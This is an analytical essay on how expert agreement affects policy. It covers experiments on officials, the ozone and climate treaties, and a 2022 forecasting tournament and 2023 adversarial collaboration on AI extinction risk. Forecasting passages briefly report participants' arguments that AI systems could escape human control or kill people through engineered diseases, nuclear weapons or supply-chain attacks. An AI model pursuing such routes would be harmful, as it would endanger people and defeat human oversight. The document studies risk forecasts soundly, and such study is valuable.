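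The best evidence that research can change what a government does comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with the national association of municipalities at a convention attended by 1,818 mayors. They invited a random group of mayors to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters increase the share of people who pay their taxes. They asked municipal staff 15 to 24 months later whether they were sending such letters. In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities were. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points, but only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the invitation changed policy in about 4% of invited municipalities.

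Hjort and colleagues accept that some mayors may simply have learned that such letters exist, and that a recommendation with no studies behind it might have worked as well. They chose the letters partly for being cheap and easy to send.

In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, predicted the effect of an early-childhood program and could then give up lottery tickets to learn what a study had found. The lottery prize was a trip to the United States, and officials gave up tickets worth about $36 on average. Those who learned the result moved their predictions toward it, and moved them further when the study was large, though about a quarter did not change their prediction.

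### Better informed but still divided

Officials can learn from experts and still disagree with one another. Lee, Nyhan and colleagues compared 743 state and local officials with 2,000 members of the public in 2017 for *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*. They asked about disputed facts such as the amount of voter fraud, whether the climate has warmed and how much tax the rich pay, and they asked smaller samples about needle exchanges and genetically modified food. On a scale from 0 to 1, officials' answers were more accurate than the public's by 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the question. But Democratic and Republican officials were generally about as far apart as Democratic and Republican voters, and they were farther apart on voter fraud.

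This is compatible with Lee's experiment, because if both parties move the same distance toward the experts, the gap between them stays the same. Among officials who had not read the experts' conclusion, Democrats and Republicans were about 1.7 points apart on both needle exchanges and rent control. That gap is more than twice as large as the shift that reading the conclusion produced in either party. Expert agreement could therefore raise support for a rule in both parties and still leave them disagreeing about it.

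The evidence is mixed on motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether it suits what one already believes. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of it among Brazilian officials, though their estimates were imprecise. On the questions Lee repeated, undecided Democrats hardly moved against rent control while undecided Republicans moved by about half a point, but that comparison included only 70 officials. Bergan and colleagues found that conservatives rated evidence for cash transfers as less convincing even when it was strong. Spohn and colleagues cite a 2024 article by Christensen and Moynihan that, according to its subtitle, found that politicians resist attempts to correct their biases more than the general public does.

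Officials can also accept an unwelcome finding and then lose interest in further research. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) told policymakers that a widely used incentive for opening college savings accounts had not worked in a large trial. The policymakers had been too optimistic about the incentive and lowered their opinion of it, but they also wanted fewer experiments afterward. This is a problem for anyone who proposes to study AI risks before legislating, because the research might stop after the first disappointing result.

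It is unclear why the officials wanted fewer experiments. They may dislike being proved wrong, distrust the study or fear public criticism. Briscese and List (2026) have published a plan for a second survey that would distinguish between these explanations, partly by telling some officials how reliable the study is. The plan contains no results yet.

### What happens when experts disagree

Lee, Bergan, Zelizer and Hjort all gave officials information that pointed in one direction, and none told them that experts were split. The effect of a split depends on what officials already believed, so it isn't simply the reverse of the effect of agreement. In Lee's study, officials who had read no expert conclusion guessed that roughly half of economists shared the view about rent control, and that nearly two-thirds of the relevant experts shared the views about needle exchanges and genetically modified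 food. These officials would have learned little from being told that economists were split on rent control, though being told that experts were split on the safety of genetically modified food might have changed some minds.

Research on public opinion has dealt with dissent more directly. In a survey experiment that varied how certain the science appeared, *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) found that even modest dissent lowered support for environmental policy. If the same holds for AI, opponents of a rule could weaken public support for it by pointing to a few prominent skeptics, without showing that experts are evenly divided.

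Surveys also link public support for climate policy to perceived agreement among scientists, but they can't establish that one causes the other. Ding, Maibach and colleagues (2011), in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions*, found this link among Americans and cited research showing that organized opponents of climate legislation had promoted the belief that scientists disagree widely. McCright (2013) confirmed the link with a national survey from March 2012, but also found that people's politics influenced how much agreement they perceived. Some people may therefore oppose a policy first and then conclude that scientists disagree.

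One explanation for the connection, known as the gateway belief model, is that people use expert agreement as a cue when they form opinions on complex subjects. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* notes that researchers have studied messages about consensus much more than misinformation that distorts how much agreement people perceive. The model may describe officials less well, since the officials in Lee's study raised their estimate of expert agreement on needle exchanges but did not clearly change their position.

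In *Assessing the Credibility of Constitutional Experts*, Braman (2022) used news stories in which legal scholars supported, rejected or were divided over the government's power to act on subjects such as guns and immigration. This comes close to the comparison needed for AI policy, but Braman measured whether readers found the experts credible, not readers' support for the policy. They were more likely to find the experts credible when the experts' conclusion suited their own views. If legislators behave similarly, each side in a divided field can find experts it trusts, and the division may have little effect on how legislators vote.

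All of these studies of dissent and perceived agreement sampled the public, not legislators. Dissent could still influence legislators through voters. If scientific disagreement weakens public support for a rule, fewer people will ask for it, and Bergan's earlier experiments suggest that legislators respond strongly to such requests. There is some evidence for each of these steps, but it comes from different policies and different groups of people.

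### What applies to AI

Lee could write his sentences about what experts had concluded because researchers had largely settled the questions he asked about. No one could honestly write such a sentence about the chance of an AI catastrophe, because experts disagree about whether it is high or low. One could write a similar sentence about safety research, which a large majority of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts wanted to expand. The experiments therefore give some idea of what would happen if legislators learned where AI researchers agree, but they don't show how much the dispute about catastrophe keeps legislators from acting.

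Even where experts agree, the effects are modest. Lee's officials moved by half a point or less, Zelizer gained one cosponsor for every 20 briefings, and Hjort and colleagues changed policy in one municipality for every ten mayors who attended. The decisions were also easy ones. No industry lobbies against a tax reminder letter, and Zelizer expects much smaller effects on prominent issues where legislators already face pressure from their party and the public. AI bills in California and New York were more like those prominent issues. But a single sentence or a 15-minute meeting is very little exposure to expertise. Years of consistent advice might achieve more, as the history of environmental treaties may help to show.

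The number of people who have to change their minds matters too. California's legislature had already passed SB 1047 and the decision was up to the governor, so winning over another 5% of legislators would have made no difference. Brazilian mayors, who have considerable power to adopt policies themselves, are the closest comparison in these experiments, but they were deciding whether to send letters, not whether to impose liability on some of the world's richest companies.

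An experiment could directly test whether expert disagreement about AI delays legislation. Researchers could randomly assign legislators to see the points on which AI experts agree, the range of their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, or nothing. They would then ask each legislator whether to pass, postpone or reject each of two bills, one requiring inexpensive disclosures and the other banning the release of risky models. A legislator who compared costs and benefits might reasonably postpone the ban after seeing the range of estimates, but would have much less reason to postpone the disclosure bill. If seeing the range made legislators postpone both, disagreement would be delaying even rules that skeptics and worried experts could both support.

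## Ozone and climate: scientific agreement and the timing of treaties

In the experiments on officials, a few sentences or minutes of expert advice had modest effects. Governments negotiating over the ozone layer and the climate received expert advice for decades. These two cases can test whether governments need experts to agree before acting, and whether agreement is enough to make them act.

### From a hypothesis to the Montreal Protocol

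In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could release chlorine into the stratosphere. CFCs don't break down in the lower atmosphere, so they would drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation would split them. Other researchers had suggested a year earlier that chlorine there would keep destroying ozone for decades. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, and many scientists and companies attacked the idea.

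Congress held hearings before the end of the year. A task force under President Gerald Ford then called CFC emissions "a legitimate cause for concern" and recommended restrictions, according to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. In 1977, Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, so the agency didn't have to prove harm. The United States also banned CFCs in most spray cans. As late as 1978, scientists agreed only that CFCs were a "potentially serious, but as yet unconfirmed, danger", according to a writer quoted in Christie's *The scientific consensus* (2009).

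The ban was cheap because companies could already sell roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. Restricting other uses of CFCs was much harder, and *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes ten years of deadlock before the treaty. Two American studies in 1979 concluded that the country could cut its CFC use by at most 25% and 50% respectively, whatever the cost. In 1982, the National Academy of Sciences suggested that the threat to the ozone layer was smaller than scientists had thought, and some members of Congress used its report to argue against regulation.

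European governments resisted for longer. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that some governments had used uncertainty as an excuse for delay. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), he recalls finding an official European negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. So uncertainty accompanied years of delay over ozone, but commercial interests would also explain much of that delay.

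In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and cooperation but did not limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. According to the National Security Archive's chronology in *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), formal talks on controls began in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The protocol required industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs and took effect in January 1989.

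### What scientists still disputed in 1987

The case for the treaty rested on theory and computer models. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in industrialized countries live. At existing emission levels, the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years. The few measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed a decrease.

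The Antarctic ozone hole was the only ozone loss anyone had observed, and scientists told the American negotiators not to rely on it. As Benedick (1999) explains in *Contrasting Approaches*, the models had not predicted the hole, CFCs were only one of several plausible causes, and the hole had shrunk in 1986. If the negotiators had relied on it and CFCs had turned out not to be responsible, they might have lost any chance of strong controls.

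Better evidence arrived soon after governments signed the protocol. Within about two weeks, an Antarctic expedition reported high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had reviewed all the earlier measurements, reported that ozone over populated parts of the northern hemisphere had declined between 1969 and 1986. Benedick says the panel implicated CFCs "beyond dispute", whereas the sociologist Reiner Grundmann writes in *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) that the panel agreed on the decline but not on its causes. According to the summary of *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), a chapter in Edward Parson's history of the ozone negotiations, the questions of the Antarctic hole and worldwide ozone loss were both first resolved in the year after the protocol.

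Benedick has some reason to emphasize how little anyone knew, since it makes the negotiators' achievement look greater. The ozone hole may also have influenced politicians even though negotiators left it out of their arguments. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the discovery with spurring governments on, and Grundmann thinks it made the problem seem more urgent.

Scientists had reached a more limited agreement before 1987. About 150 of them from many countries had spent more than a year on a joint assessment of the stratosphere. Their report of nearly 1,100 pages, published in 1986, gave governments one account of the chemistry and the measurements, which Benedick considers a prerequisite for the treaty. He told the American Physical Society in 2001 that the likely consequences of ozone depletion had been "strikingly clear" to negotiators. Governments therefore acted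 before scientists agreed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, but they already had a shared description of the danger and of what remained unknown.

Grundmann doubts that this assessment drove the treaty. He gives more weight to the spray-can ban, technical alternatives and competition between American and European companies.

### How early action became affordable

Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, so negotiators had few producers to win over. In September 1986, after 12 years of opposing restrictions, an alliance of about 500 American producers and users announced that it would support international regulation. Hobson reports that the alliance's chair said the scientific assessment had changed the industry's view.

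The companies also had commercial reasons. The spray-can ban had put American producers at a disadvantage, and they wanted their European competitors to face similar rules. DuPont, which had a quarter of the world market, identified a replacement for its main CFC product in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that DuPont still told Congress in 1987 that the science was inconclusive, so the evidence alone probably did not persuade it. Jehn (2026) writes that major producers backed a phase-out only after substitutes were found.

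Benedick says that replacements for CFCs were unavailable for nearly all uses when governments signed the treaty. DuPont had a patented process, but companies still had to test the new chemicals, build factories and redesign products. They had little reason to pay for this unless governments regulated CFCs, which governments were reluctant to do without some prospect of substitutes. Industry had warned that restrictions would endanger nearly $400 billion in capital investment worldwide. Once the treaty made clear that the CFC market would shrink, companies found alternatives sooner and more cheaply than predicted. AT&T, for example, helped develop a circuit-board cleaner derived from citrus fruit.

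Negotiators also kept the first step small. The American team judged that existing science did not justify a total ban and that other governments would not accept one. According to NOAA, the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, the protocol instead required governments to base later decisions on expert assessments. Countries could therefore sign before agreeing on how strict the limits should eventually be.

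The panel on technology was especially useful. Its organizers recruited engineers from companies that used CFCs and grouped them by use, such as refrigerants, solvents and foams. These companies now had to meet the 50% cut, so they benefited from sharing solutions. The engineers often reported that cuts could go further and faster than governments had believed, and they were usually right. Over the next decade, governments repeatedly tightened the treaty, expanding it from 8 chemicals to more than 90. Issues in Science and Technology reports a 95% reduction in ozone-depleting chemicals within 15 years.

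The ozone case is close to the earlier worked example in which acting now was the better choice. The first step was affordable and governments could revise it, while delay was harmful because CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades.

### Climate: more agreement, few binding limits

Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 and modeled it partly on the ozone assessment. Benedick had proposed such a body the year before, expecting a large international group to be more credible than the small, mostly self-selected group advising on climate at the time. The IPCC writes consensus-style reports, and over six rounds of them it became steadily more confident that people were warming the planet.

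| IPCC assessment | Conclusion about the cause of warming | What happened next in the treaties |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Observed warming could be largely natural | 1992: a framework convention gives industrialized countries the "aim" of returning emissions to 1990 levels |
| 1995 | "A discernible human influence" | 1997: the Kyoto Protocol sets binding targets for industrialized countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012 |
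| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most recent warming | 2005: Kyoto takes effect without the United States |
| 2007 | Very likely | 2009: governments fail to agree on new terms in Copenhagen |
| 2013 | Human influence extremely likely the main cause | 2015: under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own targets |
| 2021 | Human influence "unequivocal" | January 2026: the United States leaves the Paris Agreement |

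Governments adopted binding targets at Kyoto when the IPCC had found only a "discernible" human influence on the climate. By the time they met in Paris, the IPCC put the probability that people were the main cause of warming above 95%, yet the new targets were voluntary. Greater scientific confidence did not produce stricter obligations. Governments had not necessarily become less ambitious, though, since Paris covered nearly all countries while Kyoto set targets only for industrialized ones.

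Even the Kyoto Protocol required little of industrialized countries as a group. By 1997 their combined emissions were already about 5% below the 1990 level, largely because Eastern European economies had collapsed. Benedick wrote in 1999 that if every country met its target, this would delay the doubling of carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial concentration by less than a decade.

The burden was also uneven. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the United States would have had to cut emissions to perhaps 25% to 30% below their projected level. Before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement without "meaningful participation" by developing countries.

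In the 1992 climate convention, governments agreed not to use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. This agreement did not lead them to adopt strong measures.

### Why agreement was not enough

Cost is the simplest explanation. CFCs were a small part of the world economy, while carbon dioxide comes from power plants, transport, heating and heavy industry. Issues in Science and Technology argues that if cutting emissions were clearly cheap and easy, governments would readily agree to large precautionary cuts despite the remaining uncertainty.

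The costs and benefits also fell on different countries, which made distribution a problem. Coal and oil exporters stood to lose income, and developing countries wanted room for their economies to grow. Magraw (2011), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, adds that some places may gain from a warmer climate. He recalls that parts of the American government were unhappy when a 1990 conference discussed winners and losers. The ozone treaty eased a similar conflict by giving developing countries ten extra years to comply and a fund to cover their additional costs.

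Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* emphasizes national self-interest and **free riding**, in which countries benefit from others' cuts without making their own. Sunstein argues that acting on ozone was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did. A country that cuts greenhouse gases, however, pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. Because these gases accumulate, he argues, even eliminating American and Chinese emissions would not greatly reduce the problem.

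Orszag and Dinan (2011), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, point to a comparison in Sunstein's article. The United States led on ozone but resisted binding climate limits, while Britain was reluctant on ozone but supported such limits on climate. Both governments could read the same international assessments, so a general willingness to listen to scientists can't explain why each responded so differently to the two problems. The contrast can be explained by differences in national costs and benefits.

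Partisanship may also have mattered. Grundmann describes polarization as an obstacle to climate policy, and well-funded groups publicly attacked the science. But a divided electorate can't explain the Senate's 95–0 vote in 1997, so party conflict better explains later American policy.

This history does not refute the argument that uncertainty about the severity of warming delayed policy. Scientists increasingly agreed on the cause of warming but remained uncertain about how severe it would be. In 2013, the IPCC estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would probably raise temperatures by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. Grundmann notes that the problem could look minimal or catastrophic depending on the value one assumes. The IPCC narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4 degrees in 2021, but treaty obligations did not become correspondingly stricter. This is only weak evidence against the argument,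 since few years have passed and the other obstacles remain.

### What the two cases imply for AI

The ozone case shows that scientific agreement is not always necessary, at least if agreement means that scientists consider the harm established, and the climate case shows that it is not always sufficient. Grundmann (2006), in *Ozone and climate*, reaches a similar conclusion and attributes success to public expectations and pressure from leading countries.

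Neither case shows that scientific agreement has no effect on policy. After scientists resolved the main questions about ozone, more people called for eliminating CFCs, and governments strengthened the treaty in 1990. Agreement may have influenced how far governments went more than whether they started.

AI policy has no single quantity to measure, so AI experts may have no equivalent of the measurements that changed the ozone debate. Once scientists understood the Antarctic ozone hole, negotiators could aim to bring atmospheric chlorine back to about two parts per billion, and the Ozone Trends Panel could check records of ozone itself. No comparable measurement exists for the chance that AI systems will escape human control. Computing power is easy to measure, but people dispute how well it tracks danger.

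AI also changes much faster. The ozone panels could spend years studying the same chemicals, but AI developers release new models every few months. An AI treaty that governments could tighten would need much more frequent reviews, which would be difficult for any panel modeled on the IPCC.

CFC producers disputed the danger for years, so their acceptance of controls removed an important obstacle. Several leading AI developers, by contrast, already acknowledge the danger, but they may have less to gain from controls. DuPont could hope to profit from a ban by selling a replacement. An AI developer has no equally obvious substitute to sell in place of a more capable model, though it might support a safety standard that it could meet more cheaply than its competitors.

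## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe the way scientists measured ozone, so in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people with opposing views and paid them to persuade one another. It recorded their forecasts so that it could later check who had been right.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction should have led them to converge on good forecasts. The organizers also wanted to find out whether people who forecast the next few years well hold particular views about the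 rest of the century.

### Four stages and two kinds of payment

In the first of four stages, participants made forecasts on their own. In the later stages they worked in teams, compared their reasons and revised their forecasts, and each team summarized its main arguments. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers asked for explanations that would change other people's views "in the right direction". Persuasive arguments for wrong forecasts would make other people's forecasts worse, so the organizers offered bonuses to participants who were both persuasive and accurate.

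Paying for accuracy is simple when a question resolves within a few years, but for forecasts about dates after 2030, the organizers needed a score they could calculate right away. They used **intersubjective accuracy**, which measures how well someone predicts other people's forecasts. Each participant gave a probability and then predicted what the superforecasters and experts would say.

Suppose a participant believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, but predicts that the typical superforecaster will say 0.4% and the typical AI expert 3%. She scores well because those predictions are close to the actual medians, and her own estimate doesn't count against her. If she had predicted that nearly everyone shared her view, she would have scored badly.

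The score is based on the idea that someone who understands the evidence should be able to predict what other careful people will conclude. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes some evidence that people who score well also forecast near-term events accurately. Nobody knows whether that holds over decades. The score also rewards knowing one's colleagues. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Both groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so their advantage may have had little to do with understanding the risks.

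### What each group forecast

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. These medians come from the institute's 2023 working paper.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert | Which experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 30 AI experts |
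| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 29 AI experts |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | Experts from all fields |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | Experts from all fields |

People sometimes mix up these groups. Hadshar uses "domain experts" to mean only the AI experts, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) uses it to mean experts in every field. Readers can therefore easily mistake the 6% for an estimate of the risk from AI.

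Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of about six for catastrophe and eight for extinction. These gaps are far smaller than the hundredfold gap in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose organizers sorted people by their views on AI risk. In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe (4%) was nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI.

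At the 1% threshold from the earlier worked example, both medians would justify a rule against AI catastrophes, but only the experts' median would justify a rule aimed only at extinction.

The two groups also agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception came when participants divided $50 billion as if nobody were already spending anything on these risks. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave slightly more to nuclear war than to AI, which came second. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters considered AI underfunded rather than the largest danger overall.

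The medians partly depend on who took part. In a comment on the institute's announcement, a reader quoted the working paper's finding that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruists have done much to promote concern about existential risk, so a different sample of experts might have given lower estimates.

The format of the questions may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the tournament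 did not test it.

Among both superforecasters and experts, people with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates of risk. This score measures how well someone predicted other participants' forecasts. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the top-scoring fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, below the median for all superforecasters. But that group of experts had only five people. A worried expert could also score badly by overestimating how worried others were, which would not show that their own estimate of AI risk was wrong.

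### Why so few people changed their minds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, International Journal of Forecasting, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. According to the institute's announcement, this was true even of the most active participants.

The teams' summaries suggest that participants disagreed mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill so many people. Skeptics pointed to a long history of overconfident predictions about AI and argued that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Worried participants replied that recent progress had beaten expectations, and that AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains. The argument about remote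 places is strong against extinction, given the limit of 5,000 survivors, but much weaker against a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

Several participants blamed the quality of the discussion. In comments on Astral Codex Ten, one wrote that only about a third of his group had joined in, and that the organizers had apparently counted him as a superforecaster although he didn't consider himself one. Another lost interest and withdrew when nobody on his team started a discussion. When a participant complained that the skeptics knew too little, another replied that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. A biology expert couldn't persuade the superforecasters that engineered diseases were a serious danger, partly because the rules limited what he could say about how to make them. On AI, he followed everyone else's forecasts.

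Others described practical problems in the comments on the institute's announcement. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten most of his reasoning. His team had a dozen or so members, most with anonymous usernames. Another wanted live calls because he doubted he had ever changed his mind in a comment thread. A reader quoted dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

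These are anecdotes, mostly from people writing under pseudonyms. Poor engagement probably contributed to the result, but it can't fully explain why the most active participants changed their forecasts so little. The institute later tested this explanation in a smaller project that focused on AI and gave participants much more time.

Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation. Participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, knowing that nobody could prove them wrong about 2100 for decades. If they had weighed the evidence impartially, months of sharing arguments should have brought them closer together. The strongest believers in AI risk also made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, which supports this explanation.

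This evidence has another possible explanation. Someone who expects the danger to come from future systems would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. A lack of feedback can make skeptics careless too, since a superforecaster who dismisses extinction by 2100 is no more likely to be publicly embarrassed than an expert who predicts it.

### What the first results showed

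By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute published its analysis in September and summarized it in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants outscored the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

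However, individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These methods worked well because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

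AI progress surprised both groups, superforecasters more than experts. The institute compared the probabilities each group had given with the results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best high-school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
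| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide companies would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

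### Whom policymakers should believe

Forecasting accuracy in the 2022 tournament gave officials no principled way to choose between the two groups. People who had forecast the near future well were no more or less worried about the long-term risks than people who had forecast it badly. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) had raised hopes that accuracy could help settle such disputes, arguing that when the supporters of one policy repeatedly forecast worse than their rivals, they come under pressure to admit mistakes or explain them away.

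This is the most important result for policy. The reason to listen to superforecasters is their track record, but the best forecasters were on both sides, so policymakers could not use track records to decide whom to believe.

The test was weak, though. Most of its 38 questions were about subjects other than AI, and cautious people could do well on many of them by predicting little change. As Narayanan and Kapoor argued, a good record on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee good estimates of extinction risk. A link between skill and views on risk could therefore exist without showing up in these results.

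The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, and someone who trusts them can argue that officials should look only at those questions. With each group treated as a single forecaster, the experts' probability for each of the four outcomes was about 2.2 to 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios can be multiplied together, and they favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same progress in language models probably lay behind all four outcomes. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence favors the experts by only two to four to one. The experts also underestimated these outcomes, though by less than the superforecasters did, giving them an average probability of about one in four.

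The rival interpretation is that benchmark scores are evidence about whether advanced AI will arrive soon, but much weaker evidence about whether it would kill people. The survey after the tournament helps separate these questions. Respondents estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, with AGI defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labor or transform society to a similar degree. The superforecasters who responded had put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.225% during the tournament, and they gave 1% on this assumption. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%.

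So even if superforecasters accepted that AGI was coming by 2070, their median would be only half of what the experts gave without that assumption. The assumption's effect on their estimate of AI risk may be smaller still, because the later question asked about extinction from any cause. Being wrong about the speed of AI progress is a good reason for superforecasters to raise their estimates, but it doesn't show that they should adopt the experts' numbers.

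The experts' defenders can reply that superforecasters often start from how frequently similar events have happened. If that habit led them to underestimate AI progress, it could also lead them to underestimate a danger that has no precedent. The tournament can't confirm this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the superforecasters' low estimates as a neutral starting point that experts must argue against.

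More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The answer will depend on Bostrom's judgment as well as on the technology, but it should still help show which group better understood the pace of AI.

The absence of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be almost no evidence about whether superforecasters or AI experts are right about the danger. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by then at 0.01% and the experts put it at 0.35%, so its absence would raise the odds that the superforecasters are right by only about a third of one percent. The absence of one by 2050 would raise them by less than 5%. An official who postpones a rule until events show which group was right may therefore wait decades and learn very little, unless the catastrophe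 happens.

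## The adversarial collaboration between skeptics and concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its follow-up to the tournament in April and May 2023, when 22 people spent eight weeks on AI risk alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree choose together questions or tests that could change their minds. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute, and the organizers wanted cruxes whose answers would be known by 2030.

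### Two groups chosen to disagree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organizers recruited 11 skeptics from the 2022 tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for careful reasoning and a cooperative manner. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and paid for this project, suggested the first candidates. The organizers then searched more widely, including at the research groups Rethink Priorities and Epoch.

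The hundredfold gap between the groups therefore comes partly from how the participants were selected. It doesn't measure the spread of opinion among AI experts, because most of the skeptics weren't AI experts.

The skeptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on AI and the importance of this century. Most also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They tried to summarize each other's views and find cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and intervened when discussions on the project's online forum became combative. The organizers paid participants by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

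Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organizers turned the best into 33 questions, asking participants to spend ten minutes forecasting each, and asked them to spend about an hour on each of four other questions. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event it described was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

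### How little the forecasts moved

Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the political response to AI, as GPT-4 had just come out and governments had begun to react. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

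The two groups also disagreed sharply about a less extreme outcome. The median concerned participant put the probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at 32%, while the median skeptic put it at 1%. Disagreement about whether a few people could survive in remote places therefore explains only part of the dispute.

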